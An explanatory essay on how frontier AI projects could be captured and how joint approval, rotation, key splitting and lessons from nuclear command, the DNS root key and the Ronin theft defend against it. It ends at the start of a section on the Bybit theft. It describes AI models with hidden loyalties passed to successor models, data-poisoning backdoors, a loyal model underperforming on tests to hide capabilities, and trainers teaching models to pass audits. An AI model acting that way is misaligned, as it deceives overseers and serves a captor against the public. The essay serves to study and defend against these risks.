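# Rotating committees and multi-organisation oversight as defences against capture of an AI project

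## How an AI project can be captured

A frontier AI project is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently make. In late 2026 the leading ones are companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a government or group of governments could also run one. Capture means that a person or small group gains control of such a project and uses it for their own ends, against its stated purpose. Capture also includes control of the project's overseers, the people or bodies with a duty to check the project and some power to inform others, delay it or stop it. Banks, armies and audit firms have long faced versions of this problem, and many of the defences now proposed for AI come from them.

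### What there is to capture

Before anything else, an AI project needs computing power, which means large numbers of specialised chips to train a model and then run it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) quotes an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Few organisations can compete at that price, and inside each of them whoever allocates the chips has a large say in what gets built.

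A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, which can be copied. Anyone who has a copy can run the model or alter it with further training.

A model specification sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's specification centres on a "chain of command", which gives every rule and instruction an authority level. When OpenAI, a software developer and a user want different things, the model should follow the instruction with the highest authority. OpenAI adds that the document is a target, usually set up to three months ahead, and that its models do not yet match it fully. Someone trying to capture the project could therefore rewrite the specification, but this would have no effect until a model was trained on the new version. They could also secretly train a model to behave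 differently while leaving a reassuring specification in place.

The rest is the staff, who write the code, run the training and test the results, and the leaders above them. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), senior figures such as chief executives and chief scientists, along with safety and security committees, still make the decisions that would do severe or lasting damage if wrong.

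### Why control could spread

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that control of a leading AI company could matter more than control of other rich companies because countries might come to depend on its product. As AI gets better at finding software flaws, committing fraud and flying drones, defenders need AI of their own to keep up. The top companies are currently within a few months of one another, so nobody has to rely on just one. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could become a huge gap in capability, and the leading company's product might then be the only adequate defence for a country's police and army. The company could sell them systems that answer to its chief executive, or it could sell nothing and use its own AI workforce to design weapons.

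Arms makers have long sold dangerous weapons to governments without overthrowing them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson knew of no case where one had tried. He suggested this was because the weapons need soldiers to operate them, who have their own commitment to the law, and because several suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons don't need soldiers to operate them, and in a market with one, two or three leading AI developers, a coup would require little or no collusion between suppliers.

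Nobody knows how likely any of this is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks that seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, but at least some of the doubt also applies to human captors. Davidson himself said on AXRP that a general-purpose model will not fly the drones directly, so a plotter would need hidden control over hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and the military look for flaws in them.

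Capture can do harm even without a coup. A captor could bias a widely used model's answers to political questions, or hide from regulators what the newest model can do.

### Seizure, takeover and co-option

An AI project can be captured in three ways: its own leaders or insiders can seize it, a government or a faction within one can take it over, or its overseers can be gradually co-opted. These differ in who captures the project and how much the captor has to hide.

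Seizure from inside needs access and secrecy. The best-placed insiders, Davidson suggested on AXRP, are the people who do the last stages of training, where a model gets its character and goals, because they could slip in an extra step and not report it. They would do better still with the help of the team that tests models for hidden aims. If the trainers can read the testers' code, they may not even need that help, since they can teach the model to pass. (This is one reason to keep the teams apart, and Forethought recommends a separation of duties, meaning that no one person or team carries out every step.)

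An insider who hides a loyalty in a model risks being discovered later, because evidence lasts. Old weights may survive in storage, there are records of the training data, and somebody could invent a test five years later that exposes the loyalty. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested a further deterrent, which is that a company that has learned to hide a loyalty in a model should fear that the model is hiding aims of its own. Davidson was generally unconvinced, because a company that already trusts its model enough to sell it gains little new reason to doubt it. But he granted that a plotter would probably want to push the model into the military faster than rivals did, and that a company worried about its model's real aims would hesitate to do so.

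A head of government can do much of what it takes to capture an AI project openly. A president can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief because soldiers do, and may have a respectable legal case. Most of the 23% chance that nonplus gives to extreme concentration of power comes from routes that involve a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. That figure is low mainly because a company's home government can see it gaining power and intervene. The two largest routes overall are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

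Public ownership of AI companies is already a political issue in the United States. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for it, and Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues against it. Nationalisation becomes capture when the officials in charge use the project for personal or partisan ends, and the change of owner gives them the power to do so. It would not be capture if a legislature took over a project openly and held it to a public purpose.

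Co-option of the overseers is slower and may involve no plot. The overseers stay in their posts and keep signing off on the project's work, but they depend on the project for access and information, and over time they come to serve the people they are supposed to check. Evidence of this is hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment to date, redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped from the scope midway. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or an executive.

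Someone trying to capture an AI project can also remove its overseers. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The report came shortly after OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. Companies often reorganise teams for ordinary reasons, so this does not establish capture, but it does show that management can remove an internal overseer.

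### Three risk factors

A Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examines how AI could add to the risk of coups once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to institutional leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities.

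An openly loyal workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a project builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management replies that these would hurt productivity. The resulting system will comply with a request to plant a secret loyalty in the next model, because no law forbids it. In a similar military scenario, developers train robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. Part of the difficulty is that leaders have legitimate authority, so it is hard to write a rule that lets AI serve a president in ordinary times but stops it from helping the same president carry out a coup.

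A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users while advancing the interests of someone they do not know about. Forethought's main worry is that one generation of models will pass such a loyalty to the next. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation would do the same to its successor, and the loyalty would eventually reach systems that an army buys. Checks at the time of purchase may come too late, because by then the models could be working hard to pass the tests.

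When the report came out in April 2025, its account of hidden loyalties rested mostly on reasoning about future systems. Evidence from existing models has since appeared. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, cites proof-of-concept loyalties in models whose weights anyone can download. These loyalties evade black-box auditing, in which a tester sees only a model's answers. The paper also describes a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which is far short of a coup but does favour one person.

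A project can gain exclusive access to the most capable AI if rising costs or government centralisation leave only one or two projects at the frontier. Exclusive access can also arise within a project, because companies will probably restrict their most dangerous models even among employees. A chief executive may then demand to be exempt from both the restrictions and monitoring, citing productivity. If the AI is also secretly loyal to someone, that person can tell it to underperform on tests so that outsiders never learn how capable it is.

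The factors reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI can plant hidden loyalties, and a leader with exclusive access to a highly capable AI can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Which factor matters most depends on who is trying to capture the project. On AXRP, Davidson said that a company gets exclusive access by default but must keep any loyalty secret, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive access but can demand loyalty openly. A plotter also doesn't need every military system to be loyal. If 10% were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, that could be enough, because a coup succeeds largely by convincing people that it has already succeeded.

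### The people who could refuse

All three factors get worse as AI replaces staff. Anthropic gives the reason in the constitution for its Claude models (their model specification). People who tried to take power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and when enough of them refused, the attempt failed. AI that does the same work makes their cooperation unnecessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the point to whole societies, arguing that economies and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without human participation.

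Employees can check a project's leaders by refusing to carry out a request or by telling others about it. Today, a chief executive who wants a hidden loyalty in a model needs several skilled people to build it, and any of them might talk. With an obedient AI workforce, the chief executive could be the only person who knows.

The replacement of human work by AI is well under way. Pistillo and colleagues collect the companies' own figures on this. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while humans supervise, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week. People read about 50 of these,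 or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The monitoring is mainly meant to catch AI misbehaving on its own, but an improper order from an executive to an AI agent would be in the same transcripts, almost all of which go unread.

One defence against capture is to train the AI to refuse to help. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to decline to take part even when the request comes from Anthropic. Under Claude's constitution, people who steal the weights, or a group inside the company that bypasses its official decision-making, are no longer Claude's legitimate principals. This hinders a captor who has to use the model as it is, but is much less of an obstacle to one who controls training and can change what the model refuses. Forethought notes that any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could produce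 a version that acts against the original specification, and that technical staff often fine-tune models in ordinary research.

### The decisions to protect

So a captor has to control certain decisions, and a defence has to guard them. There are five.

1. Starting a training run. This is where a hidden loyalty would go in, and each generation of models helps to build the next.
2. Changing the model specification. OpenAI says that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final changes to its document. Anthropic's constitution leaves open who must approve amendments, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out.
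3. Releasing or copying the weights. A copy on a private machine runs outside the project's logs and monitors, and nobody can reliably call back weights that have gone public.
4. Using a model internally. Outsiders see least here, because company reports cover individual models at public release, as Pistillo and colleagues observe. A captor could have a powerful workforce months before anyone outside learns that it exists.
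5. Appointing or dismissing overseers. Whoever controls this can, with patience, get control of the other four.

Pistillo and colleagues have a different concern but arrive at a similar list. They want companies to declare which decisions they will never delegate to AI agents. Their examples include large training runs, internal deployments and any weakening of oversight.

A determined leader might abolish the safeguards on these decisions. Forethought replies that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove, because other powerful people would lose out and resist. Also, many potential captors are opportunists who would take power if it were within reach but would not dismantle a working system to get it.

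Joint approval requires several people to consent before an action goes ahead. It mainly hinders seizure by leaders or insiders, because no one can start a run or copy the weights alone. Rotation replaces overseers or moves them between posts, on a schedule or by lot. This works against gradual co-option by giving each overseer less time to grow close to the people they check. Oversight by multiple organisations makes takeover by a government or faction harder, provided that the organisations do not all answer to the same government or faction.

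## Requiring several people to approve a decision

The simplest form of joint approval is a k-of-n rule, which allows an action only if at least k of n approvers consent. A company might name five approvers for copying model weights and require three of them to agree. Someone who wants the weights for their own purposes must then corrupt, deceive or impersonate three people instead of one.

### From proposal to refusal

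A proposal put to the approvers should specify one action, including which weights and machine it involves, its purpose and when the permission expires. A vague proposal, such as "access for research", lets the proposer decide afterwards what the approvers agreed to.

The rule must also specify whether the proposer counts as one of the k. If so, a dishonest proposer under a two-person rule has to persuade only one other person, and who picks that person matters a great deal. Suppose one employee in ten would go along with a theft. The chance that at least one of twenty colleagues is willing is 88%, so a proposer who can choose the approver and knows whom to ask will usually succeed. If the system assigns a colleague at random, the chance that the approver is willing is 10%.

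In May 2025, Anthropic described a working two-person system for controlling access to model weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Approvers need enough knowledge to recognise a bad proposal. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) normally requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, and they must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* adds that each must be in a position to detect them, so an expert in the next room would not qualify. By that standard, a reviewer adds very little protection if they cannot follow the training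 code or see only a summary by the code's author.

Each recorded approval should be tied to exactly what was approved, so that nobody can substitute something else later. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to its most sensitive code, which shows whose key was used to sign the change. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, also calls for tamper-proof logs, so that an insider cannot erase the evidence.

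Finally, a refusal has to block the decision. If the rule exists only as a written policy, a proposer can ignore it. Software can keep the weights locked until enough people approve, though whoever administers the software may be able to override it. Cryptography can prevent this by dividing the key among the approvers. Any bypass that one person can use lets that person act alone, even under a rule that requires three of five approvers. Anthropic's 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as work still to do.

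### Choosing how many must consent

Suppose a captor can corrupt each of five approvers with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and honest approvers always refuse a proposal that serves the captor. The chance that exactly j of the five are corrupt is C(5, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5−j), where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of five. The captor wins if j is at least k, the number of approvals required. Under a three-of-five rule, the captor's chance of winning is the sum of the chances of three, four and five corrupt approvers: 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856, or a little under 1%.

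Approvers also sometimes withhold consent from a sound proposal by honest mistake. If each one does so with probability 0.1, the same formula gives the chance that the proposal passes. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that something compromises all five approvers together.

| Consents required | Captor's proposal passes | Sound proposal passes | Captor's proposal passes, with a 2% shared risk |
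|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% | 42% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99.1% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% | 2.0% |

The arrangement in the top row is worse than having a single approver, who would be corrupt only 10% of the time. It is easy to end up with, because any system in which five administrators can each act alone works this way. Each additional approval required makes capture much less likely, but the share of sound proposals blocked rises steeply towards the end, reaching 41% under unanimity. Unanimity also gives each approver a veto to bargain with.

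On these numbers, requiring three of five people to approve looks like a good everyday rule, and four of five may be worth the extra delay for irreversible decisions, such as publishing weights. Forethought suggests a similar approach for autonomous weapons, in which several people would approve orders to a large group of weapons, and more people would approve bigger changes in strategic objectives.

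The 10% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how corruptible the staff of an AI company are, and the result depends heavily on this figure. If the chance of corrupting each approver is 30%, a captor gets past a three-of-five rule 16% of the time. The 30% figure may be more realistic if the captor is the chief executive and the approvers are employees who owe their jobs, and perhaps their shares, to that person.

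### Common cause

A chief executive with that kind of hold also breaks the assumption that approvers are corrupted one at a time. A common cause is a single fact that can compromise several approvers at once, such as a shared employer, a shared software supplier, or a false report they all read.

With a 2% chance of a common cause that compromises everyone, the risk under a three-of-five rule becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856, or about 2.8%, more than three times the risk without a common cause. Raising the threshold barely helps, because even unanimity leaves the risk at 2.0%.

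Adding people doesn't help much either. A five-of-nine rule would cut the independent part of the risk about tenfold, from 0.86% to 0.09%, but the total would still be 2.1%. If the project kept its original five approvers and halved the shared risk to 1%, the total would fall to about 1.8%. Halving the shared risk therefore helps more than adding four approvers, and it avoids giving four more people access to sensitive material. The project could try to reduce the shared risk by choosing some approvers whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, or by giving approvers separate sources of information.

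AI tools add a new way for approvers to fail together. Forethought warns that several organisations could develop military AI separately and still have a single point of failure if they all relied on AI systems from one project. The same can happen inside a company. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and Claude now writes most of the company's code. If Claude had a hidden loyalty, both the author and the reviewer of a change could share it. Approval by two people would add little protection if both relied on Claude's reading of the code.

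### Dividing the work of training

Forethought recommends a separation of duties that starts before there is a finished proposal to vote on. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even once AI could do all of it. One team might write the model specification, and a second might write the general code that turns any specification into training data. A third would use that code to produce the data for a particular model, and a fourth would train it. Someone who works in only one team has much less chance of planting a loyalty in the model than someone who works in all four.

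Some tampering needs very little access, though. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Someone on the data team could perhaps do that alone. Giving a model a loyalty that guides its behaviour across many situations without a trigger is more ambitious, and Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency to sustain one.

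Second, Forethought proposes that several people review all the code used in model development. It reasons that a sophisticated, well-hidden loyalty may need very specific code, which a reviewer could notice. It concedes that two people might conspire, one writing the code and the other approving it.

Someone could still alter the model after the teams have finished. Forethought suggests computing a hash of the weights straight after training. A hash is a short string of characters that would be different if even one weight changed. The project would store copies of the hash in several safe places and regularly check the weights against them, so a tamperer would have to alter every copy as well as the model. But a matching hash only shows that the weights haven't changed since training, so the check wouldn't detect a loyalty introduced earlier.

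A fingerprint on a stored file also doesn't establish whether that file is the model answering people's questions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype to check whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs on the systems that serve real users. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. This has so far caught one rare, harmless glitch.

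When Anthropic introduced its 2025 security standard, it placed "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. It defined them as insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the people whose requests go through two-party control. Anthropic claimed only that the control makes an attacker who compromises one user account less likely to reach the weights. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

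Approval rules also have to bind senior executives. Forethought considers them the most significant threat, and they are best placed to get an exemption. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. That would make an exemption easier to spot, if someone independent of the executives sees the results. Forethought admits that such measures can slow research and that a court could demand the records as evidence, which gives a company a reason to keep fewer of them.

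### Two keys and two votes

Nuclear weapons have had approval rules of this kind for decades. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to ensure that "a lone individual" cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. It permits exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, and it specifies that war exercises are not emergencies. An AI project's rules should likewise specify what does not count as an emergency, because people who want to skip a check can usually find an urgent reason to do so.

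The Department of Defense tells its units to have as few people at any nuclear operation as the work allows. Adding approvers conflicts with this rule, because anyone close enough to check a weapon could also tamper with it. An approver who must inspect a model's weights could likewise tamper with them.

Launching a Minuteman missile, the land-based missile in the US arsenal, takes two layers of approval. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that each launch control centre has a crew of two, who must turn their switches together. The National Park Service says the switches at Delta One, a former control centre, were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. The two crew members produce a single launch vote, and the missiles need a second vote from another control centre or an airborne command post. A rogue launch from the control centres would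 therefore take at least four people in two places, along with the codes that enable the missiles.

The designers worried equally about crews who might refuse a genuine order, the case covered by the "sound proposal" column of the table. Under their arrangement, no single crew can launch the missiles or prevent a launch. One centre can try to inhibit a launch, but several others can override it. If every crew in a missile field were compromised, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio.

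The Air Force also monitors everyone with access to the weapons, to lower the chance that any one person is unreliable. Wiese reports that this programme removes people who might launch without orders and people who might be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. That makes sense for a nuclear deterrent, but screening approvers this way would be a mistake for an AI project, because it would remove the people most likely to refuse an improper request from the project's leaders.

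### Who gives the order

These checks test whether an order is genuine, but they don't limit the person who gives it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers are bound to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal. A valid order is therefore a common cause by design, because every crew that receives it is supposed to vote the same way.

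The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began partly as a safeguard. Dumbacher recounts in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman adopted the practice to limit what his generals could do. The National Security Council wrote it down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, and it still rests largely on policy tradition. Later safeguards, such as coded locks on the weapons, also guarded against unauthorised use. Protecting the arsenal from rogue officers concentrated power in the president, whom the officers could not check.

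The usual argument for sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide on a response. The argument is much weaker for a first strike, when there may be time to consult, and several bills before Congress address that case. One would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, but it would not require a second person to approve the order. Dumbacher cites polling in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but considers legislation to limit first strikes unlikely to advance.

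An AI project could easily reproduce this weakness. If the chief executive's wish is enough to justify copying the weights, five approvers will all sign once they confirm that the request is genuine. They need the right to refuse a genuine request because it is a bad one. An AI project also seldom has the excuse of a ten-minute deadline, because training runs and changes to a model specification take long preparation. Most urgent decisions are to stop something, such as shutting down a misbehaving model or cutting off a stolen account. A project can let one person take these steps and still require several people to reverse them.

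### Four skipped checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew they were on board. It was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles with their warheads removed, six under each wing. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, traced what went wrong in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

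The error began when staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two original pylons of missiles with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the internal document that crews used for their daily work. That document still listed the original pylon, whose missiles still contained warheads because nobody had prepared it for the flight.

Four groups should have caught this, starting with the crew that opened the storage facility, which had to verify every weapon inside before doing anything else. That check should take about 45 minutes. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew then each had to check the payloads again. The first group did not do its check properly, and the other three did not follow the procedure either. *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, from the US military's news service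 DVIDS, reports that the bomber's navigator inspected the missiles under the right wing, which were harmless, but not those under the left. *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the warheads then sat at Barksdale for nine hours until a crew there followed the procedure and found them.

The four checks at Minot were far from independent. If they had been, and each had missed an armed pylon one time in ten, all four would have missed it once in 10,000 flights. The Defense Science Board suggests that the crews may have skipped the procedure because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved. They also worked in a system that had grown lax over the years. Some crew members did not think "verify" meant they had to look. To save time, convoy crews had begun hooking up the trailer while the first check was still under way. A sheet of paper placed somewhere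 on the pylon had replaced the placards and orange cones around harmless missiles. Bomber units had dropped the signed handover, with serial numbers, that missile units still used.

No one at Minot was corrupt, which makes the case more worrying for joint approval. The table assumed that honest approvers always refuse a captor's proposal. If each honest approver instead signs one proposal in five without reading it, the captor's chance of getting past a three-of-five rule rises from under 1% to about 14%, even with no common cause. Busy approvers who see hundreds of routine requests for every bad one could easily be that careless.

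The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers and storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in separate buildings. It also found that inspections had not detected the decline in procedures, partly because they tested so little. Sometimes a unit had to prepare only one aircraft. The board wanted inspectors to evaluate all the tasks involved in readying the full bomber force. For AI projects, Forethought proposes realistic exercises in which a designated team tries to insert a secret loyalty or get hold of a model without guardrails. The same team could occasionally send the approvers a bad proposal and count how many sign it.

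## Dividing the keys to a model

Cryptography can enforce a three-of-five rule for copying model weights even if the people who run the servers want to ignore it. The project encrypts the weights, divides the decryption key into five pieces and gives one to each approver. Two approvers, however senior, cannot open the file because two pieces reveal nothing about the key.

### Splitting a secret

The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*, which opens with a puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. No two groups can lack the same key, because together they contain at least six people, who must be able to open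 every lock. The cabinet therefore needs a separate lock for each of the 462 possible groups of five.

Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. If any two of three approvers should be able to recover the secret, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Each approver gets one point on the line.

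| Approver | x | y = 7 + 4x | Remainder after dividing y by 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 19 | 6 |

If A and C meet, they can work out that the line rises by 8 while x rises by 2, so the slope is 4. Going back one step from A's point gives the secret, 11 − 4 = 7. Any other pair gets the same answer. A alone has only one point, and a line through it could start at any value. For example, a secret of 3 would fit a slope of 8, and a secret of 10 would fit a slope of 1.

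A's piece still leaks a little information. If A knows that the slope is a positive whole number, A also knows that the secret is below 11. Shamir fixes this by keeping only the remainders after dividing by a prime number, here 13, and choosing the slope at random from 0 to 12. Every possible secret from 0 to 12 then fits A's piece with exactly one slope, and all are equally likely. More computing power would not help A, because a single piece contains no information about the secret.

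A three-of-five rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to pin down, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree. The dealer can also issue new pieces without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve that starts at the same height. A thief who steals one piece in spring and another after the change in autumn cannot combine them. (Old pieces still work with each other, so the holders have to destroy them.)

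Shamir also described a hierarchical version, in which any three pieces are enough to reconstruct the key and a company's president holds three, so the president can act alone. An AI project that gave one person this power could still truthfully say that it had divided its key. Outside reviewers should therefore count how many pieces each person holds.

### Signing without assembling the key

Secret sharing is vulnerable when the pieces are combined. In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert their cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Anyone who has tampered with the device can keep a copy of the key and sign alone from then on. The person who dealt out the pieces could also have kept a copy of the key.

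Threshold signatures let the holders of a split key sign without ever putting their pieces together. An RSA signature is a number representing the message, raised to a secret power. Suppose the message is 2 and the secret power is 7, which a dealer has split into 3 and 4. One holder calculates 2³ = 8 and the other 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying the results gives 128, which is 2⁷, the correct signature, and neither holder has learned the secret power. Real systems use remainders after division by an enormous number, so nobody can work back from a result to the piece that produced it. Fuller versions let any k of n holders sign, and some let the holders create their pieces jointly, without a dealer.

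A multi-signature scheme is simpler. Each approver signs with their own complete key, and a program goes ahead only if it counts enough valid signatures. There is no master key to steal, but someone who can replace the program can change that requirement.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates internet names into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine. These signatures form a chain with the root key at the top. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the root key under contract to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. The company Verisign operates a second key, which signs the root list itself. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign submits its public keys a month or two before the quarter in which they will be used, and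 the root key signs them at a ceremony.

According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the DNS root key stays inside sealed devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them. Each of the two facilities has seven outside "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

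An officer takes home an ordinary metal key to a safe deposit box at the facility. The box holds the officer's smart card between ceremonies. The policy publishes the PIN, 11223344, which is the same for every card, so the security comes from the safes and the people in the room. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists a minimum of about a dozen people, including an administrator who follows a script, a witness who records any departure from it, two people who open the two safes, an outside auditor and someone from Verisign. The organisers try to have at least four officers present in case one cannot do the job.

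A backup of the root key has stronger protection. The operator encrypts it and divides the key to the backup among seven other outsiders. Five of them must contribute their pieces to recover that key. No person or organisation may ever hold all of it, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their piece. The encrypted backup remains at the facilities, so the holders could not use it without the operator's help.

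Officers and holders are volunteers. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for integrity, some understanding of the system and a spread of countries and cultures, and candidates must pass a background check. The operator selects them, so they depend on it for their positions but not for their income. It can require an officer to retire after five years, but it replaces at most one officer per regular ceremony for length of service, starting with the longest-serving. The holders of the backup pieces have no term limit, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that three of the seven have served since 2010.

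For everyday use, though, the division depends on procedure. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if too few officers can attend and the current signatures are about to expire, staff film the event and drill open the safe deposit boxes. Staff could physically do the same on any other day. They would need several colleagues to cooperate, and a drilled box is hard to hide, but there is no mathematical barrier. A US government diagram from 2008, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, showed an alternative in which several organisations would each hold a fragment of the root key itself.

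The operator can also replace the root key. It began signing with a new one on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. The change went to plan, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. If someone stole the root key, the operator could introduce another, with some expense and disruption, but an AI company has no such remedy for stolen weights.

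### Four keys in one company

The Ronin Network is a blockchain, a shared transaction record, built for the online game Axie Infinity. A "bridge" moved currency between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and the bridge paid out if five of them signed. On 23 March 2022, attackers used five keys to withdraw 173,600 units of Ethereum's currency and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI valued the theft at $620 million and blamed hacking groups linked to North Korea.

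Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the attackers deceived one Sky Mavis employee and from there obtained all four keys. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a separate body. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO had given it permission to sign some transactions on Axie DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Nobody noticed the theft until 29 March, when a user complained that a withdrawal had failed.

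Once the attackers were inside Sky Mavis, they held four of the nine keys and needed only one of the other five to meet the five-key threshold. This was weaker than having a single approver, because any of the five would do. Sky Mavis had chosen the low threshold because some validators kept falling behind the network, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), and it raised the threshold to eight after the theft. Attackers with the same four keys would then have needed four of the other five.

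Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to have 21 within months and eventually more than 100. More validators help if other people own and run them, but 21 keys on Sky Mavis's own servers would have been no harder to steal than four. The forgotten permission is also a warning for AI companies, where an approver on holiday could easily lend a colleague their access. Someone should regularly check who can actually produce each signature, as well as who is listed as the key's holder.

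### Three signers and one display

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its currency in an offline wallet that needed at least three signatures to make a transfer. On 21 February 2025 its signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves emptied the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

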